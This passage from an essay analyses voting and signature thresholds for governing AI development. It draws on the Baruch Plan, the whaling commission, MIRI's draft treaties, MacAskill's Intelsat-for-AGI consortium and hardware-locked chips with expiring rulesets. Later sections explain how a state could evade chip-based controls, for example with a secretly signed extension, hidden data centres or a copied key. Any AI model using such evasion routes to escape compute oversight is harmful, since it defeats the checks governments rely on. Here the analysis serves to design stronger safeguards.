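Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and he rejected any weakening of the veto. Without it, the Soviet Union could expect to lose votes, since Poland was its only reliable ally on the commission. The American plan would also have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors and stopped the Soviet bomb programme while the United States still had its own bombs. In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspection, but he did not give it up over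 punishment.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the main proposals of the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That vote would have satisfied almost any supermajority rule, but the Soviet Union could still refuse to take part. Negotiations continued until 1948, when the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the plan. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

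It is unclear how much the veto dispute contributed to this failure. Acheson thought that Baruch's provisions on punishment added nothing useful and would almost certainly prevent Soviet agreement. But the Soviet Union was already working hard on a bomb and objected to the inspections and to the order in which each side would disarm, so it might well have refused even a plan that left the veto alone. The episode is therefore better evidence that a large majority cannot make up for a missing great power than that the veto clause ruined an otherwise acceptable deal.

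Punishing a great power over atomic weapons in 1946 might have required the others to go to war with it, whatever the voting rule. With the proposed AI chips, keyholders could enforce a decision on training by refusing to sign a licence, provided that the hardware was secure and the state had no other chips.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, put part of Baruch's idea into practice by giving no member a veto on its board. In February 2006 the board voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran's nuclear programme to the Security Council. But only the Security Council could then impose binding sanctions, and any of its permanent members could veto them.

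### What outvoted states did about whaling

The main objection to a supermajority is that states that lose important votes will leave. The International Whaling Commission has tested this over several decades. Its members can change the rules on catching whales with three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and no member has a veto. However, a change does not bind a member that formally objects in time.

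In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. Twenty-five members voted in favour, seven voted against and five abstained. The measure needed three-quarters of the votes cast and received 78%, so two supporters could have defeated it by switching sides. Many supporters had joined only in the previous few years and did not hunt whales. Under a supermajority rule, the power to admit new members can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

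Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union formally objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan agreed to do the same after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Japan kept hunting whales under a provision that lets each government issue its own permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify, and Japan replaced it with a smaller one. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland had not objected, but it left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium.

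Japan made a last attempt to change the rules in September 2018. It proposed to allow some commercial whaling again and to let catch limits be set by simple majority, but lost by 41 votes to 27. Only 18 votes against were needed to keep the moratorium in place. In December Japan announced that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. The next day it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, while ending its hunt in the Antarctic.

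Japan, an important member, did leave after losing, but only 37 years after the original vote. In the meantime, the moratorium changed what many states did. Of the seven that voted against it, Brazil, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union gave up commercial whaling, and Russia has not resumed it. Japan, Norway and Iceland eventually returned to it. These changes were due partly to American pressure and not only to the voting rule.

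The International Whaling Commission could tolerate a few objectors because whaling by three countries does not cancel the benefits of everyone else stopping. An AI agreement could tolerate fewer. If the keyholders banned a type of training run that could cause a global catastrophe, one state that exempted itself could still cause it. A formal right to object would make a supermajority rule easier for states to accept, but it would also let each of them opt out of the most important restrictions.

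Many international organizations do allow members to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those that used majority or weighted voting than in those that required unanimity. They suggest that weaker states want a right to leave as insurance against later decisions that harm them. If so, a treaty that combined a supermajority with locked chips would take away both the veto and the insurance, and a state would have to trust the other keyholders a great deal before it joined.

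### The voting rules in two draft treaties

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. All of the council's active decisions would require consensus, so any member could block a change. Each member could also veto decisions by the technical body that ran the system from day to day.

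The draft applies the same principle to single training runs. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with some possible exceptions. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approved it in writing. The inspectors would sign on behalf of their countries, so this is effectively a 2-of-2 rule, although the draft does not use chips to enforce it.

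With two members, no supermajority is possible, because the only options are to let either member act alone or to require both to agree. The council could admit more states, and other countries might join its discussions without voting, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that a small number of decision-makers keeps the agreement flexible. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a small council has low decision costs, which makes it practical to require every vote. The other parties to the treaty bear the exploitation costs, because they must follow rules they cannot vote on.

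The draft makes one exception for emergencies. The head of the technical body could change the computation limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore end an emergency restriction by refusing to approve it.

A second draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes much closer to a supermajority without vetoes. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It shares much of its text with the other draft but differs from it on most of the important decisions. The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states would each have one vote on its fifteen-member Executive Council.

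| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both countries approve | Agency reviews it; no reply within 30 days means approval, unless the agency extends its review |
| Allow exceptions to the 10²⁴ FLOP limit | Technical body decides; either country can veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Keep an emergency change beyond 30 days | Both countries agree | Simple majority of the council |
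| Amend the treaty | Both countries agree | No party to the treaty votes against it |

Two-thirds of fifteen is ten, so the ten elected members could allow training runs above the limit even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all voted against them. The two leading AI powers seem unlikely to accept this. The notes to the draft acknowledge that governments might not trust an international organization with so much authority, and suggest an agreement between the United States and China as an alternative. The draft also keeps unanimity for amendments, so the majority could not rewrite the voting rules over a single state's objection.

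Leaving either agreement would be much harder than leaving the whaling commission. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, before it left, surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger option, in which new chips would need continuing approval from several countries and would stop working if a state withdrew and the others refused to renew the chips' licences. They leave this out of their draft, which uses only what they call minimal deterrence.

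The two drafts make different political assumptions. Scher and colleagues plan for governments that do not trust each other, and give the two strongest a veto. The notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe its council as suited to a world where many governments already recognize a common interest in stopping superintelligence. Posner and Sykes would expect states to accept a lower threshold under those conditions.

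## The case for weighted votes in a consortium

Every voting member of MIRI's two councils has one vote. Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to what they pay or supply. Supporters argue that the states providing the money, chips and researchers for advanced AI should hold most of the votes. Those states could train large models without anyone's permission, so they have little reason to join a body in which countries with no AI industry can outvote them.

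Weighted voting suits a consortium, in which several governments build advanced AI together and stop building it separately. A consortium is meant to approve its own training runs, and the voting rule mainly protects the allies from each other. A scheme between rivals would fail its purpose if allies could approve their own runs.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan of this type is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls his proposed project "Intelsat for AGI", after a satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticize.

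The consortium would have nine founders. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Other governments and large companies could buy shares and become ordinary members.

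Members would stop training frontier models on their own. Under the draft treaty in the note's appendix, a member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the consortium's approval and with oversight to check that the model could not automate much of AI research. The consortium would hire one or more companies to build its own models. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

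MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from two things. First, the developers would have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time. Without close competitors, they could slow down at a dangerous moment, and he thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable. Second, no single country would control the result. He argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one democracy is, because each member will demand protection from the others. He also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group probably won't, even though one leader might. Neither benefit requires China's consent.

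The argument about the median leader depends on how the group votes. Suppose each of the nine leaders has an independent 10% chance of wanting dictatorial power (an invented figure). The chance that five or more do is about 0.1%. But if one country has more than half of the votes, its leader always casts the deciding vote, and the chance that this leader wants dictatorial power is still 10%. The argument therefore works only for decisions that the largest member cannot make alone.

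### Who could pass and block decisions

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither trained models above the limit without permission nor attacked a member. Half of this would be divided equally and half by population. Ordinary members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

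Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Major decisions include what values and limits to train into the models, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it).

With weighted votes, a member can pass a decision alone if its share of the votes reaches the threshold, and can block one alone if the other members' combined share does not. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other members 48%, so the United States could pass or block any ordinary decision even if all the others voted against it.

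| Decision | Who could pass it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | US alone | US alone |
| Major, in the main proposal | US, five other founders, and two-thirds of votes in total | US alone, any four founders, or members with over a third of votes |
| Major, in the draft treaty | US and members with about 14.7% of votes | US alone, or members with over a third of votes |
| Decrypting the model weights | Any six founders | Any four founders |

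The nine founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so they could pass one without outside support if all nine agreed. If eight of them shared 15% of the votes equally and one of those eight voted against, the other founders would have about 65% and would need outside votes.

MacAskill leaves the main proposal's founders' test out of the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the treaty, the United States could overrule all eight of its founding partners with the support of ordinary members holding 15% of the votes. Under the main proposal, any four founders could block the United States, even though they might together hold only 7.5% of the equity. Most of the allies' protection therefore comes from the founders' test rather than the weighted vote.

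The percentages also assume that every share counts in the total, but no one would vote the shares that companies had bought or that were still unsold. If the consortium counted only votes that countries could cast, and only founders had joined, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. Even if countries in good standing could vote with their 10%, it would have 67.5%. At the start, the United States would have enough votes by itself to pass major decisions, and under the draft treaty it could amend the treaty alone.

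The draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include approving a member's training run above 10²⁷ FLOP or changing that limit. Read literally, the draft would let the United States do both with its own votes. The allies would have more influence over the general rules. Enforcement is a major decision, and a two-thirds vote is required for the consortium's responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions that its AI development would have to meet. The allies could therefore help set the safety standard, but the United States would decide whether a particular run met it.

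### Split weights and kill switches

MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the consortium's data centres once AGI existed. A voting rule would not prevent that, so he does not rely on votes alone to restrain the country.

His first safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. Each founder counts equally here, whatever its equity. The United States could not decrypt the weights alone or prevent the other eight from doing so. It could therefore veto a model's release while six allies had the technical means to release it anyway.

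Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one way to split the weights. The method protects weights in storage, but a model has to be decrypted before anyone can use it. Half of the consortium's computing power would be in the United States, so complete copies would often be running there. The chips would have to keep the weights secure even from the people who controlled the building, or Americans could obtain them. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only if it is technically feasible.

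The second safeguard is a set of data-centre kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. If each leader could act alone, New Zealand could shut down American data centres that the United States had mostly paid for. Halting a training run would then take far fewer states than approving one.

In a footnote, MacAskill admits that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept this. He mentions a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. That might be easier to accept, but it would be a much weaker threat. If the chips were divided in proportion to the founders' equity, the eight allies would own about 22% of them, or less than 3% each on average.

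### How Intelsat voted

The United States has accepted similar limits before, in the original Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite system alone, but chose a joint project largely to gain influence in developing countries during the Cold War. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them.

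The United States kept the first negotiations small. It avoided the United Nations because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote per state. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, so the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress committed the country to a global system.

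Each member's votes matched its quota, the percentage of the costs that it paid. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of telephone traffic. They counted international calls and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of places like Hawaii and Guam. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives 61.0%. The nineteen quotas listed there add up to 100, so 61.0% is almost certainly correct.

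| Member | Votes in 1964 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Intelsat's governing committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority could settle most questions, so the United States could win those votes alone. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which in 1964 meant 73.5 votes. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so the United States could block these decisions but needed allies to pass them.

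The United States needed 12.5 votes from other members to pass a proposal. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so even with their support the United States needed four more from Europe. Britain, France or West Germany could each have supplied all four.

For some decisions about the first satellites, however, the requirement dropped to 8.5 votes if the committee had not agreed after sixty days. That was exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had, so a united Europe could hold up one of these decisions for two months but could not stop it. The United States still could not act alone. Against a united Europe it needed all three of its other partners, and Japan's two votes could have decided the matter. (Britain's 8.4 votes were a tenth of a vote too few to be enough on their own.)

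The balance would change as more countries joined. The agreement limited newcomers to a combined original quota of 17% and reduced existing members' votes in proportion. At that limit, the United States would still have a guaranteed majority, with about 50.6% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan would together have only about 7.1 votes, no longer enough for the United States to meet the lower requirement with their support alone. But the newcomers' 17 votes would be more than enough to meet either requirement, so the United States could pass even an important decision without any of the other states that had negotiated the original agreement.

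Intelsat's formula has an advantage over a fixed two-thirds majority. It set the threshold at the largest member's share plus some extra votes, so that member always needed another's support, however big its share became. Under a two-thirds rule, a member whose share rises above two-thirds can decide alone. MacAskill could avoid the problem of unsold shares by copying this part of the Intelsat agreement too.

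It is harder to judge how well these rules worked under pressure. Forethought notes that the committee made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, because members who know they would lose a vote have a reason to compromise, but the record contains little direct evidence of this.

### The American share after 1973

The interim agreements required the members to negotiate a permanent replacement, which took effect in February 1973. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) set up a board of governors and capped each governor's votes at 40% of the total, however much the governor's country used the satellites. It divided any excess equally among the other governors.

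Important decisions now needed approval from either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. The United States had lost its majority. With 40% of the votes, it could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to vote with it to block the second, so it no longer had an automatic veto.

According to Forethought, all sides in the 1964 negotiations thought that the American lead in satellites would shrink and that Europe would later be in a stronger position. The United States accepted that prospect in return for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions, especially the type of satellite.

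MacAskill would also start with an interim treaty, and replace it within five years of the creation of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But AGI might increase the American lead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to promise to give up influence. The allies would also have less to bargain with in the renegotiation, since their chips and researchers would matter less once AI could do the research. They could insist on renegotiating before AGI was likely to arrive, though nobody knows when that will be.

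### The IMF and ITER

A state can have a veto with less than half of the votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives larger economies more votes. Changing its founding articles or the quotas that determine members' votes requires 85% of the votes, and changing the articles also requires the approval of three-fifths of the members. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it is the only member that can block these changes alone, though it cannot pass anything by itself.

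The IMF's first articles set the threshold at 80%, and amendments in 1969 and 1978 raised it to 85% while the American share of votes was shrinking. Without the increase, the United States would have lost its veto once its share fell below 20%. A veto depends on both the threshold and the member's share, so a powerful member can protect itself by negotiating over either.

The veto has also slowed reform. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a plan to give China and other emerging economies larger quotas. It took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress did not approve it until the end of 2015.

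China has a similar position at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. It has roughly a quarter of the votes, and the most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes and two-thirds of the members. Britain and the Netherlands joined with about 3% and 1% of the votes. Forethought's overview of voting rules tentatively concludes from cases like this that Western allies would accept weighted votes in a joint AI project, since most opposition to weighted voting has come from developing countries. Generalizing from banks might be wrong, because people expect those who put more money into a bank to get more votes. About a fifth of the organizations in one dataset used weighted voting, which is most familiar from development banks and bodies that regulate commodity trade.

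ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is a better guide to what rivals might accept. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Forethought puts Europe's contribution at 45.6% and each of the other six at 9.1%. The founding agreement requires votes to reflect contributions but leaves the distribution to the council's rules of procedure. If votes matched contributions exactly, the other six members together could narrowly outvote Europe, and Europe would need only one of them for a simple majority.

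These weights matter less than they seem to, because ITER requires unanimity to approve the budget, admit members, change how members share the costs, adopt amendments and choose its director. The United States, China and Russia have accepted a system in which another member has five times as many votes as each of them has, but each can still block any of these decisions. Fusion has much less military importance than AGI would, so if rivals want vetoes over the budget of a fusion reactor, they will probably want them over an AGI project.

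The table compares the rules for important decisions. The largest member cannot pass such a decision alone under any of these rules, assuming that every share in Intelsat for AGI counts toward the total.

| Organization | Largest member and its share | Requirement | Can it block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | US, 61% | 12.5 votes more than the largest member has | Yes |
| Intelsat, 1973 | US, at most 40% | Four governors with two-thirds of votes, or all but three governors | No |
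| IMF | US, about 16.5% | 85% of votes | Yes |
| ITER | Europe, 45.6% of contributions | Unanimity | Yes, as can every member |
| Intelsat for AGI | US, 52% | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Yes |

An AI scheme that included China could use weighted voting, as the IMF does. Suppose the United States had 35% of the votes, China 25% and the other members 40%, and approval required 80%. The United States and China would each have a veto, so the result would be much the same as requiring both to sign. MacAskill's plan differs in who gets the votes, and he intends it to give the United States control of ordinary decisions as well as a veto.

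### China and the danger of a race

The most obvious objection to the plan is that it gives China almost no power. China could join as an ordinary member, but even if it bought all 23% of the equity on sale, it would need about another 10% to block a major decision, and it could never block an ordinary one. If it stayed outside and wanted to remain in good standing, it would have to prove that it was not training models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the consortium's permission, which in practice could mean the permission of the United States.

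MacAskill leaves China out of the founding members because he presumes the United States would refuse. Under his proposal, countries in good standing would instead get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused these terms.

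The promise about sovereignty is probably the most important of these benefits to China, and the hardest to believe. Non-members could not vote on how the consortium enforced it, and a country with a large enough lead in AI might not need to keep the promise. The threat to cut off trade would be weaker against a country that could make its own advanced chips. A veto over the consortium's training runs would be worth much more to China than a share of its profits, but the plan does not include one.

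Excluding China could also lead to a race. MacAskill lists this risk and the danger of conflict as disadvantages compared with a global project under the United Nations. He still prefers the smaller group, because he thinks it is more feasible, needs fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and cannot be deadlocked in the Security Council. He argues that the allies could pool their resources and get far enough ahead in the race to be able to slow down. He concedes that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but he would gladly accept that in return for more control over its development.

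This works only if rivals respond to a growing lead by giving up. Intelsat could ignore Intersputnik, the satellite system the Soviet Union set up in 1971, because it stayed small, but a rival AGI project might be dangerous even if it was small and behind. Rivals could also respond by attacking. MacAskill suggests that countries left out of an American AGI project might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war, and he counts this as a reason for the United States to share control with its allies. China could make the same threats against a consortium that left it out.

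### American control

MacAskill accepts that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI. He thinks the likely alternative is that the United States or its companies build AGI alone and other countries have no vote, so even a veto over a few major decisions would be an improvement. The plan looks much worse when compared with an agreement between the United States and China, or with a project open to every state on equal terms, so the case for it depends largely on whether either of those is possible.

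The case for weighted votes also depends on whether the allies could persuade the United States to accept limits. MacAskill suggests that they first form a coalition among themselves. They could offer money, which may matter if the largest training run costs a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, as he expects on current trends. They could also offer researchers who would be uneasy about working for a purely American project, or threaten to withhold essential equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites. But it would be giving up control over a far more powerful technology with more important military uses, so it might also resist much harder.

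MacAskill worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic, and that involving more countries would make it harder to keep the model weights secret. In the newsletter edition, he adds that he has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI research by AI systems will speed up progress only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. If he is right, there is less need for a monopoly that could slow down at the critical moment.

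The plan gives the allies little say over when to slow down. Pausing training is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could order or refuse a pause with its own votes. The allies could force a pause only if the scaling policy already required one or if they used the kill switches, which the United States might never agree to install.

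## The case for different thresholds for different decisions

Some of the plans described so far use more than one threshold. In MacAskill's consortium, one founder might be able to switch off data centres, while releasing a model would take a large majority. Intelsat required fewer votes for some decisions after sixty days. Petrie and Aarne's chips would allow similar variety, and an update could depend on other conditions as well as signatures.

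The argument for varying the threshold is that some mistakes are easier to undo than others. If keyholders halt a safe training run, the developer loses time and money but can resume from a saved copy. If they loosen a needed rule, a developer may train a dangerous model before the keyholders notice. On this view, halting a run should take few signatures and loosening the rules should take nearly all of them. Renewing the existing rules should take a number in between, because if they lapsed too easily, chips that people depend on would keep shutting off.

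An invented scheme with seven keyholders might look like this:

| Act | Signatures required | Keyholders who can prevent it | If too few sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large run or renew its licence | 6 of 7 | 2 | The run does not start, or stops when its licence expires |
| Renew the existing ruleset | 4 of 7 | 4 | Chips fall back to the baseline ruleset |
| Tighten the ruleset | 5 of 7 | 3 | The old ruleset continues until it expires |
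| Loosen the ruleset | 6 of 7 | 2 | The old ruleset continues until it expires |
| Change any threshold | 7 of 7 | 1 | The thresholds stay as they are |

The table has no row for halting because keyholders halt a run by refusing to renew its licence. Requiring six keyholders to renew a licence is therefore the same rule as letting any two halt the run. Renewing the ruleset can have a lower threshold because the ruleset governs every chip, not just one run.

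The thresholds for starting and continuing a run also affect each other. If a run needed five signatures to start but six to continue, two opponents could not prevent it from starting, but they could end it at the first renewal. A sensible developer would therefore want six supporters before spending anything. If a run needed six signatures to start but only four to continue, it could lose two supporters and still go on, which would make long projects easier to plan but also harder to stop.

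### Who gains from a deadlock

The default outcome, listed in the last column of the table, matters as much as the numbers, because a state that is happy with the default needs only a blocking group, while a state that wants something else needs the full number of signatures.

Suppose adopting a new ruleset takes six signatures out of seven and the old one is about to expire. If chips stop working when it expires, the states that want to train models need a new ruleset, so any two cautious states can hold out for stricter rules. If expiry instead frees the chips from all restrictions, any two permissive states can hold out for looser ones. Which states have the bargaining power therefore depends on what happens at expiry, even though the threshold is six in both cases.

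If the ruleset never expires, the chips keep enforcing the current rules by default. How stable those rules are depends on both the threshold for tightening them and the threshold for loosening them. Suppose the chips enforce a single ceiling on risk, and seven states accept risks of up to 1%, 2%, and so on up to 7%. As in the earlier example with three states, each state signs for a lower ceiling if the new ceiling is at or above its own limit, and for a higher ceiling if the new ceiling is at or below that limit.

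| Signatures to tighten | Signatures to loosen | Where the ceiling ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | Anywhere from 2% to 5%, depending on where it started |
| 4 | 4 | 4% |
| 2 | 6 | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | Back and forth between 2% and 4% |

If lowering the ceiling takes five signatures and raising it takes six, a ceiling of 3% stays in place, because only two of the seven states would sign to lower it and only four would sign to raise it. A deadlock can preserve an old ceiling whenever the two thresholds add up to more than the number of states plus one, which is 8 here. If they add up to exactly 8, the ceiling settles at the same value wherever it started. If they add up to less, for example two to lower and four to raise, two states could lower the ceiling to 2% and four others could raise it to 4% again, as often as they liked.

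Requiring two signatures to tighten the limit and six to loosen it would follow the argument from irreversible mistakes most closely. But it would let two states impose a lower limit on the other five, which is what major states fear about voting. A real agreement would probably require more signatures to tighten, and whoever writes the first ruleset would then have a lasting influence.

Different thresholds also give states a reason to argue about which kind of decision they are making. A new ruleset might halve the computation most developers could use but exempt one type of chip. Its supporters would call this tightening, but a rival that made no such chips might call it loosening. A chip could compare two rulesets that consisted only of numerical limits, but if rulesets can be arbitrary programs, no general method can decide whether one permits everything the other does.

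The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has one way to settle disputes over which threshold applies. Its Executive Council decides procedural questions by a majority of its members and substantive ones by two-thirds. If members disagree about which kind a question is, it is treated as substantive unless two-thirds of the council decide otherwise, according to the text published by CTBTO, the organization preparing to carry out the treaty. Keyholders could similarly treat any disputed change as a loosening.

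### Renewing a three-month ruleset

In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, every ruleset has an expiry date. The signed update includes a lifetime, perhaps three months, which a clock inside the chip tracks. The approvers, the few powerful keyholders who must all sign any change to the rules, might start with lifetimes of one month to fix early bugs quickly. They could lengthen the lifetimes as the software became more reliable, and shorten them again if AI began to advance faster.

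An expiry date puts more pressure on states than a scheduled review does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Miotti and Wasil, the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, under which states would meet at least once a year to review the limit on training computation. A review obliges states to discuss the limit, but if they disagree, the old limit stays in force unless the treaty provides otherwise.

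Lifetimes could also be much shorter than three months. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the same type of chip, the researcher David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) wants governments to be able to update the chip's rules perhaps every ten minutes, so that they can respond to an AI catastrophe. Since a chip's owner can block an update, governments could count on such a quick response only if the old rules also expired within minutes. With ten-minute lifetimes, the rules would need about 13,000 renewals every three months. No government could deliberate over each one, so software would have to sign most of them, and whoever controlled that software could switch off the chips.

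Aarne and Petrie also consider letting owners choose when to update, under threat of retaliation if they fall behind. An owner could then show that its chips had the new rules and secretly restore the old ones. If the chips prevented this, a state could still delay its own update until everyone else had installed theirs. It would be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbade.

Forced expiry avoids these problems but creates another. If the approvers cannot agree on the next ruleset, every chip locks down. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the current ruleset, even though changing it takes all of them. With three approvers, the possible thresholds for an extension are:

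| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to shut down every chip | Approvers needed to prolong the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

If an extension needs all three signatures, any one approver can shut down the whole system by withholding its signature until the ruleset expires. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the system could then disable everyone else's.

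If an extension needs two signatures, no single approver can threaten to withhold it, but any two can threaten the third. Carrying out the threat would normally stop their own chips too, so it would be most credible if they depended on AI less than the third did. But a signed extension is just a file, so the two might be able to load it onto their own chips and keep it from the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if a group of approvers used it to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

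If one signature is enough, no approver can stall the system by refusing to sign, but a single approver can cheat. Suppose the current ruleset expires on 31 March. In early March, new evidence of danger persuades all three approvers to sign a stricter one that starts in April. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset until the end of June and loads it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists, so they continue to allow the runs that all three governments have just agreed to forbid.

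As the table shows, making a shutdown harder always makes cheating easier. More approvers would relax this trade-off. With seven approvers and a threshold of four, any four could shut down the chips and any four could prolong the old rules. But new rules would then need all seven signatures.

### Detecting a secret extension

One way to guard against secret extensions without raising the threshold is to make chips prove to outsiders which version of the rules they are running, and to prevent them from returning to an old version once they have installed a new one. A state could get around this by moving some of its chips to a secret data centre and claiming they had disappeared in transit, because outsiders would then be unable to check those chips.

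A more ambitious safeguard would restrict the approvers. Each one would keep its secret key inside a guarantee processor, which would number every signature and record what it had signed. If an approver had signed a new ruleset for April to June, the processor would not sign an extension of the old one for the same months. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. The approvers would also need to be sure that no government had kept a copy of its key outside the processor, since a copy could be used to sign anything.

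### What a majority could not take away

Another approach is to have chips revert to a baseline ruleset when their current ruleset expires, so that an approver that refuses an extension can stop only the computing that the baseline does not allow.

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. It could allow any computation on a small cluster with limited network bandwidth, up to roughly the computing power a criminal could get from consumer chips anyway. It could also permanently allow particular jobs once certain authorities had approved them, such as running a finished model that had passed its safety tests. Governments could then never use the chips to censor small models everywhere.

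Aarne and Petrie think a baseline that permits most uses other than AI research might make extensions unnecessary. But frontier research would still stop when a ruleset expired, so the approver with the least interest in that research would have the strongest bargaining position.

Keyholders could also limit what future rulesets may contain. States would probably most want to ban rules that single out a particular country, but a chip cannot check for that. For example, a rule against all runs above 10²⁷ FLOP formally applies to every state but mainly affects the few with enough chips to attempt one.

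Davidad proposes a limit that a chip might enforce more easily. Governments should be able to decide which computations a chip will run, but no update, whoever signs it, should let them read or tamper with the owner's data. A hostile majority could then stop a company's training run but not use the chips to steal its model. The restrictions should also be public, so that no government has a secret way to switch off someone's chips.

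Davidad also wants updates to be able to permanently narrow the range of future rules, which would make promises between states more credible. For example, keyholders could promise never to restrict clusters below a certain size. This would reassure small companies and universities, but it would still bind everyone if developers later learned to train dangerous models on clusters that small.

A ratchet, under which rules can only loosen, is a broader promise of the same type. Aarne and Petrie expect that states adopting one after a major AI incident would pause frontier research and install the first restricted chips only in data centres that ran approved models. Research would move onto the new chips gradually as the rules loosened.

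Even if updates were optional, states could encourage owners to install ones they might otherwise avoid. Suppose a later version of the rules let a developer control how other people used its models. Research chips could block transfers of advanced models to any chip without this version, so an owner who wanted the models would have to update.

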